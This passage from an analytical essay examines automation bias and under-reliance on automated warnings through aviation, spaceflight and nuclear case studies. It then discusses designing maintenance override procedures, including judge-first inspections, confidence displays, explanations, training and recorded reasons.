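GAO doesn't describe either trial as a case of automation bias. However, coaching the crew without correcting the algorithms could have caused such bias, by leading the crew to make commission errors, in which they followed wrong advice they would otherwise have sensibly refused.

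### Grounding an F-35 over a missing record

The F-35's logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), keeps electronic records for many of the aircraft's parts and uses them to help determine whether the aircraft may fly. In *Weapon System Sustainment* (March 2020), GAO found that these records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS would then signal that an aircraft should stay on the ground even though maintainers knew they had installed the parts correctly and the aircraft was safe. Squadron leaders sometimes flew it anyway and accepted the risk. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and manual workarounds, about the working time of 22 people.

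Here too people overrode the software, and GAO's findings give them a fair amount of support, though how much depends on what the missing record contained. A maintainer can see that a part is there and properly fitted, but not how many hours it flew before it arrived. For a part with a fixed life, those hours may be exactly what is missing. An override is well founded when the maintainer can check the missing information by looking at the part, and close to a guess when the flight hours are unknown, yet both might appear in a log as "flew despite grounding".

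False groundings waste hours, and if nearly every grounding turns out to be a paperwork problem, a squadron will reasonably start to assume the next one is too. GAO found that the Defense Department had no process for measuring how well ALIS performed, so a squadron leader had no official figure for how often a grounding was genuine.

### A metal particle in a Super Puma gearbox

On 25 March 2009, maintenance staff found a metal particle on a magnetic chip detector in the main rotor gearbox of G-REDL, an AS332 L2 Super Puma helicopter that carried oil workers over the North Sea. The gearbox failed on 1 April, 36 flying hours later. The main rotor separated from the helicopter, and all 16 people on board died. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traces the failure to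 a fatigue crack in one of eight planet gears and concludes that the particle was the only indication that the gear was failing.

The helicopter also had a health and usage monitoring system. According to AAIB's *Initial Report 1* (2009), the system's sensors recorded vibration and chip detections. The operator transferred this data to a ground computer, usually once a day, to look for trends. Neither this system nor any other existing method gave maintainers a further warning after 25 March.

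The automated monitoring gave no warning, but a piece of metal on a plug suggested that something might be wrong. The operator at first took the metal seriously and, according to IMechE's *Crash helicopter's gearbox 'failed' with tragic consequences*, began planning to replace the gearbox with one from another helicopter that was undergoing heavy maintenance. A week later, the helicopter was still flying with the suspect gearbox. Jarvis and Sleight list the actions that followed the discovery as a contributory factor because, as a result of them, nobody recognised the particle as a sign of a deteriorating gear.

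People missed a problem that the monitoring system had not reported, but calling this an omission error would require evidence that the lack of a warning reassured someone. The official findings contain no such evidence and list the misread particle and the lack of further warnings as separate factors. A team that never looked at the vibration data could have misread the particle in the same way.

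An engineer can't tell how reassuring the lack of a monitoring alert is without knowing how often the system detects failing planet gears. Suppose the particle meant a 10% chance that a gear was failing, and the system wrongly flagged 5% of healthy gearboxes. If the system detected 90% of failing planet gears, the lack of an alert would lower the chance of failure to 1.2%. If it detected only 10% of them, the chance would still be 9.5%.

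A clean chip detector was also weaker evidence of a sound gearbox than it seemed. Jarvis and Sleight found that a ring of magnets inside the gearbox made a detector less likely to catch debris from the part that failed. AINonline (2012) adds that a particle can stick to a detector without closing the electrical circuit that triggers a warning. The AAIB recommended that the manufacturer introduce further detection methods, such as analysing debris in the gearbox oil.

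FlightGlobal reports that the flight recorder showed chips accumulating three minutes before the gear failed. This final warning came too late and reached nobody, and the crew's first sign of trouble was a sudden fall in gearbox oil pressure. The commander made a routine radio call and declared an emergency 12 seconds later (Werfelman, 2012, *Fractured Gear*).

### Six chip warnings over the sea off Japan

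The crew of a US Air Force CV-22B Osprey had far more warning. The Osprey is a tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. A gearbox on each wing drives the rotor. On 29 November 2023, the left gearbox failed near the Japanese island of Yakushima, 49 minutes after the first warning, and all eight people on board died.

Each of these gearboxes has three chip detectors. When metal debris bridges a detector's electrodes, the system passes a current through it to burn it away. If that works, the cockpit display shows a "chip burn" advisory, with no sound. A third advisory in one flight meant that the crew should "land as soon as practical", which advised against extended flight but left the place and time to the pilot. If the debris won't burn away after three attempts, a "chips" caution appears with a tone, and the crew should "land as soon as possible".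 The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives this sequence:

| Time | Cockpit indication | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| **13:50–13:51** | First and second chip burns | Continued, as the rules allowed |
| **14:03** | Third chip burn | Continued towards Okinawa, almost 300 nautical miles away, with an airfield about 10 miles behind |
| **14:09 and 14:18** | Fourth and fifth chip burns | Continued |
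| **14:21** | Chips caution | Turned towards Yakushima, about 60 miles away, although there were closer places to land |
| **14:36** | Chip detector failure | Waited for another aircraft to take off, then began a normal approach |
| **14:39** | Gearbox failure | Lost control |

The pilot did not dismiss the warnings at first. After the third, he told the crew to note the times so they could see if the warnings became more frequent, and to watch for other signs of trouble. None appeared in the cockpit, and oil temperature and pressure stayed normal until the gearbox failed.

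When a message about a failed chip detector appeared, the pilot said he was no longer worried, because he assumed a faulty detector had caused the earlier warnings. The flight engineer reminded him that the chips caution was still showing. Laboratory tests later found debris on all three of the left gearbox's detectors and confirmed the detection system had worked as designed.

This last step does look a little like automation bias, since the pilot used one automated message to explain away six others. But by then he had flown on for more than half an hour after the third warning and was already on his way to land. The message may have delayed him by a few minutes at the end, but it can't explain the earlier decision to head out over open water.

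The board found that the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions both caused the crash. It listed seven human factors, including inadequate real-time risk assessment, ineffective teamwork and problems with instruments and warnings, but not automation bias. The crew received correct alerts and gave them too little weight, which is under-reliance. The pilot also had other demands on his attention. He was commanding both his own aircraft and the others in the exercise, and he spent the three minutes after the second warning coordinating a new route with other participants. Two crew members were trying to fix an intelligence receiver.

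The cost rule worked out earlier for gearboxes suggests that even a small risk of a crash justifies landing. The Air Force paid $91.9 million for each aircraft. If landing after the third warning had cost $100,000 in delay and repairs, it would have been worthwhile at any chance of a crash above about 0.11%, without counting the lives of the eight people aboard. The exercise also included a spare Osprey with a maintenance team, which could have met the crew on the ground.

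Two of the crew had seen a chip burn before, which may have made the warnings seem harmless. The Daily Beast, citing NBC News, reports at least seven cases of gearbox chipping without deaths since July 2022. But seven safe outcomes are poor evidence that the risk is low. Even if each case had carried a 35% chance of a fatal crash, there would be about a 5% chance that all seven ended safely. If some of those crews landed immediately, their cases are even weaker evidence of what happens to a crew that keeps flying.

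After the first chip burn, the aircraft's vibration monitoring system began recording signs of trouble in the bearing of the gear that probably cracked. Maintainers download these data after a flight, and the crew can't see them in the air. A vibration reading would have been a valuable independent check on the chip warnings because a faulty chip detector couldn't have affected it.

The office that manages the Osprey programme had rated an internal gearbox failure as remote or improbable in its safety assessments, but recognised that one could destroy the aircraft and kill the crew. The U.S. Air Force board found that the office had not adequately passed these findings to the services. ABC News' *Weak spots in metal may have led to fatal Osprey crash* calls this criticism a rare move. According to KSL's *Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear and pilot decision*, crews must now land as soon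 as practical after the first chip burn and as soon as possible after the second. The programme office was also working on showing pilots vibration data during flight. The stricter landing rule leaves less to a busy pilot's discretion. It will cause more unnecessary landings, but that seems a minor drawback.

### Columbia and the prediction that engineers discounted

In January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a Boeing engineer used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry, but engineers concluded that the real damage would be less severe. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

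The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives a more complicated account of the shuttle damage analysis than the story people often tell, in which engineers ignored a correct computer. Early coverage encouraged that story. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* reported investigators' view that engineers might have "arbitrarily dismissed" the result.

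Crater calculates the depth of penetration, p, as

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ^0.27 (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) τ^(1/6)),

where L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the foam, and S and τ are the strength and density of the tile. V is the foam's speed at right angles to the tile, and V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. If the shape and speed stay the same, the predicted depth rises in proportion to the diameter. A piece three times as wide makes a hole three times as deep, at least according to the formula. Tests had covered only small pieces:

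| | Tested or valid range | Foam in the Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Volume** | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| **Diameter** | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| **Density** | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| **Speed** | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The engineers discounted Crater's result for two reasons. The program left out a dense lower layer in each tile that is much stronger than the surface, and in tests with small projectiles it had predicted deeper holes than actually occurred. But those projectiles were about one four-hundredth the size of this block, and nobody knew whether Crater would still overestimate the damage from something so large. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts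 in California.

Crater's alarming prediction was about the tiles, but the foam fatally damaged the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, so the prediction was not right in the way the popular story suggests. The board's findings, as listed by Spaceflight Now, include that damage and say that NASA's tools for assessing debris strikes, including Crater, were inadequate.

For the leading edge, the team used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Of the 15 possible impacts the team identified, one was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that because foam is less dense than ice, an impact at up to 21 degrees would not penetrate. Some engineers were uncomfortable with that step, but nobody analyzed the panels further. This was probably the more serious of the two mistakes,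 because the analysts dismissed a warning about the part that was actually damaged.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account is evidence of under-reliance rather than automation bias, but only in a limited sense. The engineers were using the Crater model so far outside its tested range that it would have been unwise to believe its estimate, though wiser to treat it as a reason to look at the wing. They wanted to look, and NASA staff made three separate requests for images of Columbia in orbit, but managers ultimately declined to obtain them. The engineers' assumptions and doubts never fully reached those managers, who had grown used to foam strikes and saw them as a maintenance problem.

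The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also criticised the wider organisation. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), it found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when tools for a fuller assessment were available. An account of the accident has to include the people who had the authority to order a photograph, as well as the engineers and the program they disagreed with.

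### The risk estimate for Davis-Besse

People set aside an alarming calculation in the Columbia case, but at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a calculation helped to justify delaying an inspection. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel, the NRC wanted the nozzles at the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressure.

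GAO reviewed the decision in its 2004 report *Nuclear Regulation* and found that the NRC had used a flawed risk estimate, which omitted possible corrosion of the lid and understated the danger. GAO also found that even this low estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. If officials had accepted the estimate and applied their usual limits, they would have had grounds to shut the plant down.

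That makes automation bias an unlikely explanation. The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant run past the end of the year largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The estimate may have served mainly to support a choice that officials preferred for other reasons. More scepticism about calculations would not have helped much, since officials had already gone beyond what this one permitted.

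The case also shows that whether an error counts as automation bias can depend on who had the contrary evidence. In 2000, workers at Davis-Besse found and photographed rust-coloured boric acid deposits on the vessel lid, a sign of the corrosion that the estimate left out. GAO found that the NRC's oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant's condition. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, an official who could not reasonably have learned of the deposits was not showing automation bias. Plant staff who knew about the deposits had the evidence but underrated it, a failure that did not depend on a calculation.

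### Why the cases lean towards ignored warnings

None of the official findings on these cases names automation bias as a cause.

| Case | What the tool or calculation indicated | What people believed | What prevailed | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **USS Mason, first trial** | Parts needed attention | The prompts were unreliable | The crew's view | Under-reliance, for correct prompts only |
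| **F-35** | The aircraft should not fly | The parts were sound and the records wrong | Sometimes the squadron's view | Often a sound override |
| **G-REDL** | No further sign of trouble | The particle did not mean a failing gear | The belief about the particle | Misread physical evidence |
| **CV-22B** | Metal in the gearbox | There was time to continue, and later that a detector was faulty | The pilot's view | Under-reliance |
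| **Columbia** | Severe tile damage | The program overstated the damage | The engineers' and managers' view | Under-reliance on an untested prediction |
| **Davis-Besse** | Risk too low, yet still above the usual limit | The plant could run until February | The regulator's decision | None |

Accident reports are not good evidence that experts ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. A maintainer who obeys a false alert usually removes a healthy part, which does not lead to an accident investigation, while a crew that ignores a correct alert may crash. The reports will therefore contain far more cases of ignored correct alerts, even if obeying false alerts is much more common.

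Each outcome tends to leave a different kind of record:

| | The person follows the alert | The person overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **The alert is right** | A success story from the programme office | A breakdown or accident report |
| **The alert is wrong** | A repair-shop finding of no fault, if anyone tests the part | Usually nothing |

Accident reports distort the picture most by leaving out correct overrides. Suppose crews override 1,000 alerts in a year, 990 of them false. Of the ten correct alerts, two lead to accidents. Investigators will study only those two overrides, both wrong, although 99% of the year's overrides were right. Programme offices select for successes instead. The Army told GAO that predictive maintenance had helped it avoid four serious aircraft accidents, but GAO does not say how many sound parts crews removed in the process.

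Incomplete records can mislead even careful investigators. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on at least seven flights, five of them Columbia's. The board debated whether NASA had missed an obvious trend, then noticed that Columbia had more often carried a camera that could photograph the tank, and concluded that this probably accounted for the pattern. Camera coverage may not be the whole explanation, since foam loss appeared on five of Columbia's 26 photographed flights but only two of the other shuttles' 47. If every photographed flight had been equally likely to lose foam, the chance of Columbia having at least five of the seven would be about 5%.

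### What hindsight changes

Readers of the Osprey report know which messages mattered, but the crew had seen many others that day. While refuelling at Iwakuni, they dealt with faults in the GPS receiver, the system that folds the rotor blades, an exhaust deflector and two jammers. Most were side effects of a software glitch that kept restarting the mission computer. These faults make it easier to understand how six more messages might not stand out, though the board doesn't claim that they made the crew take the chip warnings less seriously.

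The excuse that a danger was clear only in hindsight is weaker when checking would have taken little effort. People could have seen that a photograph of Columbia's wing was worth having without knowing that the wing had a hole in it. The Osprey crew could have decided to land at an airfield 10 miles away without knowing that a gear was cracking. Investigators can fairly ask whether the risk, as people could have judged it at the time, justified the effort of the next check. G-REDL is harder to judge, because taking a gearbox apart is a lot more work than requesting a photograph, and operators presumably sometimes find particles that turn out to be harmless.

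The purpose of an investigation also affects its findings. The AAIB is not allowed to apportion blame. The Osprey board gathered evidence for possible lawsuits and disciplinary action, and it chose its seven human factors from a standard Defense Department classification. A report can therefore describe what a psychologist would call automation bias without using the term, or use the term where a psychologist wouldn't. An outsider who applies the label later needs evidence of what people relied on, which these reports often lack. Everyone aboard the Osprey died, and the board could reconstruct the pilot's reasoning only because a microphone had recorded him explaining it.

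### The missing fleet data

Routine maintenance records could correct for much of this if they listed every alert, whether the maintainer accepted it and the part's condition. GAO's 2022 review of the four US services includes no such dataset. It describes what officials said about the USS Mason's crew, but not how many prompts the crew received, accepted or rejected. Most of the services judged predictive maintenance by combining professional judgement with existing measures, such as how often aircraft were fit to fly. It isn't possible to tell from these whether crews followed the right alerts.

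The Air Force had proposed measures that would track which parts crews removed because of a prompt. These measures would provide the data for the left-hand column of the table above, but only if repair shops also tested the parts. They would not track overrides, so they could not show whether a squadron that rejects alerts is correctly identifying false ones or has just been lucky.

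## Designing the step at which person and tool disagree

The design of the form or screen where maintainers record overrides can change their decisions. The designer must first choose whether the maintainer assesses the gearbox before or after seeing the alert.

### Who judges first

In a judge-first procedure, the maintainer gives a verdict before the tool does. Psychologists call this kind of procedure a cognitive forcing function, meaning a rule or device that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer. According to the research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, three kinds of forcing function failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

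In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult an AI either before or after answering difficult diagnostic cases. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher. The AI alone scored close to 90% and doctors without it 75%, so anything that made doctors hold on to their own answers would tend to lower their scores. Where maintainers are more accurate than the tool, answering first could produce better results.

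Judging first may not make people more independent either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five specialists diagnosed 82 cases alone and then reviewed an AI's answers, while three other specialists and three residents had the AI's answers from the start. The two groups were similarly accurate, but the final answers of those who judged first correlated much more strongly with the AI's (0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75). The groups were small and made up of different people. The AI was also right far more often than the specialists were on their own, so moving towards its answers was mostly sensible.

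The surest benefit of having people judge a case before they see the tool's output is therefore the record of their initial judgment. With that record, Everett and colleagues found that consulting the AI raised doctors' scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. They couldn't make that count for doctors who saw the AI first, because those doctors had no earlier score to compare.

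Judging first added about a minute and a half to a ten-minute case among doctors who followed the instructions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. Six of the 43 doctors in Everett's judge-first group didn't follow the instructions in every case, even in a supervised one-hour session. Maintenance crews on a night shift with an aircraft due out at dawn will probably follow such instructions less often.

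A tool's advice can also reach people earlier than intended. In a German breast-screening programme, the AI's verdict was already visible in the list of examinations. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists used it to decide which software to read an image with. A work order headed "predicted gearbox failure" would also reveal the advice early, as would sending a maintainer to inspect one particular gearbox only because the tool had flagged it.

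A supervisor can hide which gearboxes were flagged by adding unflagged ones to the inspection list. In the fleet of 1,000 used earlier, adding 54 unflagged gearboxes to the 54 flagged ones costs $27,000 if each inspection costs $500. If a failure costs $1 million and alerts sway maintainers as much as in the earlier example, knowing about the alerts leads them to replace about 22 more healthy gearboxes, for a net loss of about $690,000. The $27,000 would be small by comparison even if the real influence were much weaker. If a failure costs $5 million, hiding the alerts isn't worthwhile, because the maintainer should follow the alert whatever the inspection finds.

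If the tool is a language model, the maintainer's verdict should also be hidden from it. In Everett's trial, the doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it wasn't given them. These doctors were partly getting their own opinion back, so the trial compared more than the order of judging.

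*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 model configurations included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, when given a doctor's reasoning that left it out. GPT-4o, from 2024, dropped by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed, so some newer models may largely avoid the problem. A technician's opinion can't affect a fixed limit on a vibration reading. But a technician using a troubleshooting assistant like NIVA's should give it only the symptoms and readings, and record any diagnosis where the assistant can't read it.

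### What the tool shows

At a minimum, a tool can show just "replace gearbox", which is quick to read but doesn't help the maintainer tell a good alert from a bad one.

Adding a confidence figure helps only if the figure is accurate. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 72 people whose trust rose with the confidence the AI displayed. They would presumably have trusted an overconfident model too much.

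The figure shown also has to be the right one. The example tool catches 90% of failing gearboxes, but only 8.3% of its alerts are correct. A maintainer who sees "90%" beside an alert will probably think the gearbox is almost certainly failing, while one who sees "8%" may dismiss an alert worth acting on. It would be better to show the chance of failure beside the cost threshold, for example "8% chance of failure; replace above 1%".

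Raw sensor trends let the maintainer look for specific reasons to doubt an alert, such as a reading that jumped just after someone refitted the sensor. Interpreting these trends takes skill and time, and a trend that agrees with the alert isn't independent confirmation.

Studies of explanations have produced the most contradictory results. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues reported two experiments with people doing their usual kind of work in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). In one, 48 Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, and half also saw a heatmap marking the areas that most influenced the score.

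| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI when it was right** | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| **Overruled the AI when it was wrong** | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| **Discrimination (d′)** | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty items and the accuracy on sound items. The last row is approximate because it comes from applying the formula used earlier for the newcomer and the veteran to the averages in the first two rows.

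Heatmaps improved accuracy for both the factory workers and the radiologists, apparently for different reasons. The factory workers became much better at telling right advice from wrong, without taking longer. The radiologists mostly became more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong. Their accuracy still improved overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. With a less accurate AI, the same change could have made them less accurate.

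The difference probably arises because the heatmap helped factory workers check the AI's answer more than it helped radiologists. A factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with the picture of a faultless product on the same screen and quickly see whether a component is missing. A radiologist still has to do the hard part, deciding whether the highlighted shadow is a lesion, so the heatmap makes the AI's answer look better founded without making it much easier to check.

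Other research fits this account. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. In a study of more than 1,500 people described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong. Explanations may also make no detectable difference, as with the hydraulic parts. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that users valued the explanations and spent time looking at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions users accepted or make them significantly more confident. A shipyard therefore can't find out whether a scheduling tool's explanations improve its schedules by asking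 planners if they like them.

Fluent text is a particular risk because people tend to believe a plausible paragraph without examining it, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) points out. The paper proposes countering under-reliance by showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. This is reasonable if the tool deserves more trust than it gets. But the USS Mason crew's distrust was partly justified, and a persuasive paragraph beside each prompt might have led them to make unnecessary repairs.

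For a gearbox, the most useful explanation tells the maintainer where to look. "Vibration pattern typical of damage to the input bearing; check the magnetic plug nearest to it" is better than a list of the model's most influential readings, because the maintainer can check whether it is true.

### How easily the maintainer can check

A designer can also make the check easier, for example by adding an oil-sampling valve that can be used without opening the cowling, or by showing the latest laboratory result on the same screen as the alert. Many jobs need easier checks, but that isn't sufficient, because people still skip easy ones. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate gauges in plain view and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

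The value of a check also depends on whether it can change the decision. When a failure costs $5 million, the usual inspection can't, but a stronger test might. Suppose a laboratory oil analysis catches 95% of faults and clears 95% of healthy gearboxes, and its errors are independent of those of the tool and the inspection. About 46 gearboxes have an alert and a clean inspection. Replacing them all costs $2.28 million. Testing them all and replacing only those the test flags costs an average of $380,000 before the price of the tests, including the cost of the rare failure the test misses. Each test is worth up to about $42,000, far more than such an analysis is likely to cost. An organisation that can afford either a better explanation or a better test, but not both, should probably buy the test.

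### Training people on the tool's failures

Warning people that a tool can be wrong does little by itself. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, gave this warning to engineering students using the life-support simulation described earlier. One group also practised with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. When the aid later missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first miss had presumably taught the other students the same lesson, but learning it that way would be too dangerous in a real helicopter.

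The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with about the same share in each group. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which students practised with wrong diagnoses instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing.

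Each experiment had only about two dozen participants, but together they are fairly good evidence for training people on every important kind of failure. For the gearbox tool, that means false alerts, missed faults and a sensor that has stopped sending data. If no simulator exists, old cases with known outcomes would work. The main danger is teaching too much distrust. Someone who sees the tool miss two of ten faults in training may expect it to keep doing so, so they should be told the real miss rate, or how uncertain that rate is, before going back to work.

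### What people have to answer for

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that the link Mosier describes between feeling accountable and making fewer errors also holds for students. But a manager can't simply order people to feel accountable. When researchers imposed accountability on airline pilots in an experiment, it made no significant difference, perhaps because professional pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students did make fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

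If maintainers can be blamed only for overriding the tool, obeying every alert is the safe choice for them. Asking them to show how they checked the alert weakens this incentive, because a careful check counts in their favour whether they follow the tool or override it.

### What a better screen cannot fix

Kahn and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, divide the causes of automation bias into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. User factors include what people know about the tool and how far they trust it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts through a software update, which were meant to keep drivers attentive while the car steered itself. Drivers got no training, only a written summary that they could skip. The update changed the technical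 design, but a driver who overestimated the system could keep overestimating it.

Kahn and colleagues compare Airbus and Boeing. Airbus sets hard limits that stop a pilot from flying the aircraft outside its safe range, while Boeing sets soft limits that warn the pilot but let the pilot override them. Both approaches have good safety records when the maker applies them consistently and pilots understand them. Maintenance software involves the same choice. A tool can block the aircraft's release until someone replaces the gearbox, or it can warn and let a qualified person decide. A hard limit prevents foolish overrides, but if the tool is often wrong, people will find a way around it, as F-35 squadrons did.

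A new screen helps least with problems at the organisational level. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are similar missile defence systems, but the Army made automatic engagement the default and, according to critics, trained its operators with rote drills. In 2003, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had confirmed the wrong target. The operators could have refused, but they had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy relied more on human judgement, but in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although AEGIS had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft.

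Paperwork can also push people towards the tool, though less obviously. Privacy International obtained training materials for an algorithm that makes recommendations in British immigration cases. Officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. In Privacy International's later complaint to a UK regulator, lawyers for people affected say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. The lawyers' account doesn't show how many of those recommendations were wrong, and the files won't either, because officials don't have to record why they accepted a recommendation.

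There is some evidence from medicine that one-sided rules change decisions. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot trial of software that asked US doctors for a written reason when they prescribed an antibiotic for certain respiratory infections. If they gave none, the software noted this in the patient's record, where other doctors could read it. Doctors who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything. The pilot found no significant effect, but a larger trial cut inappropriate prescribing by seven percentage points, according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. The rule was deliberately one-sided, and it helped because the guidelines were usually right.

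With alerts, the effect of a one-sided rule depends on the cost of a failure. In a hypothetical case, the rule makes maintainers accept 7% of the 46 or so alerts they would otherwise override after a clean inspection. If a failure costs $1 million, they should override all of them, and the rule wastes nearly $100,000 per inspection period. If a failure costs $5 million, they should accept them all, and the rule saves about $155,000. An organisation could therefore have a good reason to make overriding harder, but it should first calculate the effect.

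Even then, a one-sided rule leaves a record in which nobody can compare the reasons for overriding the tool with the reasons for giving in to it. It would be better to ask for a short reason whenever the maintainer's recorded verdict differs from the alert, whatever the final decision. Radiology residents did something similar in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. When they changed their rating of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output, they recorded whether it had pointed out something they had overlooked or they trusted it more than themselves. The reasons were fairly evenly spread. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A supervisor reading such a record can at least see whether a decision rests on new evidence about the part or on trust in the tool.

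### One disputed gearbox alert

The following procedure combines these choices for one gearbox in the example fleet. The tool has issued an alert, a failure would cost $5 million, and the next planned inspection is 100 flight hours away.

| Step | Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent inspection** | A maintainer inspects the gearbox as one of several on a list and records the findings and a verdict before seeing the alert | Evidence that the record is useful; mixed evidence that judging first reduces bias; engineering judgement for the disguised list |
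| **Recorded reasons** | The maintainer sees the alert and writes a short reason for following or overriding it | Some evidence from medicine that one-sided rules shift decisions; engineering judgement for asking in both cases |
| **Second reviewer** | Someone else arranges an oil analysis and interprets it without knowing the first verdict | Laboratory evidence that a busy second person at the same display adds little; engineering judgement for the choice of test |
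| **Safe default** | The helicopter stays on the ground for up to one day, and if there is still no result, the crew replaces the gearbox | Engineering judgement, supported by the cost calculation |
| **Feedback to the model** | The repair shop's finding or the gearbox's later condition goes into the training data, not the maintainer's decision | Evidence that wrong labels mislead models; engineering judgement for the routine |

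The maintainer finds nothing wrong and records "sound". The software then shows the alert, with its 8% chance of failure and the 1% threshold for replacement. The clean inspection has lowered the chance to 2%, which is still above the threshold, so on the evidence so far the gearbox should be replaced. The maintainer may still disagree and write "override: plug clean, no noise". Another test would do more to settle the disagreement than arguing would.

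The second reviewer needs different evidence more than a higher rank. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Reviewers may also hesitate to contradict a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists giving second opinions on mammograms had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person. This is a good reason to hide the first maintainer's verdict from the reviewer, although the study had four second readers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

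If the oil analysis finds nothing, the chance of failure drops to about 0.1%, well below the threshold, and the crew leaves the gearbox in. If the analysis finds a fault, the chance rises to about 28%, and the crew replaces the gearbox. Most gearboxes removed this way will still be healthy, and the crew should know that beforehand, or they will soon decide that the procedure doesn't work.

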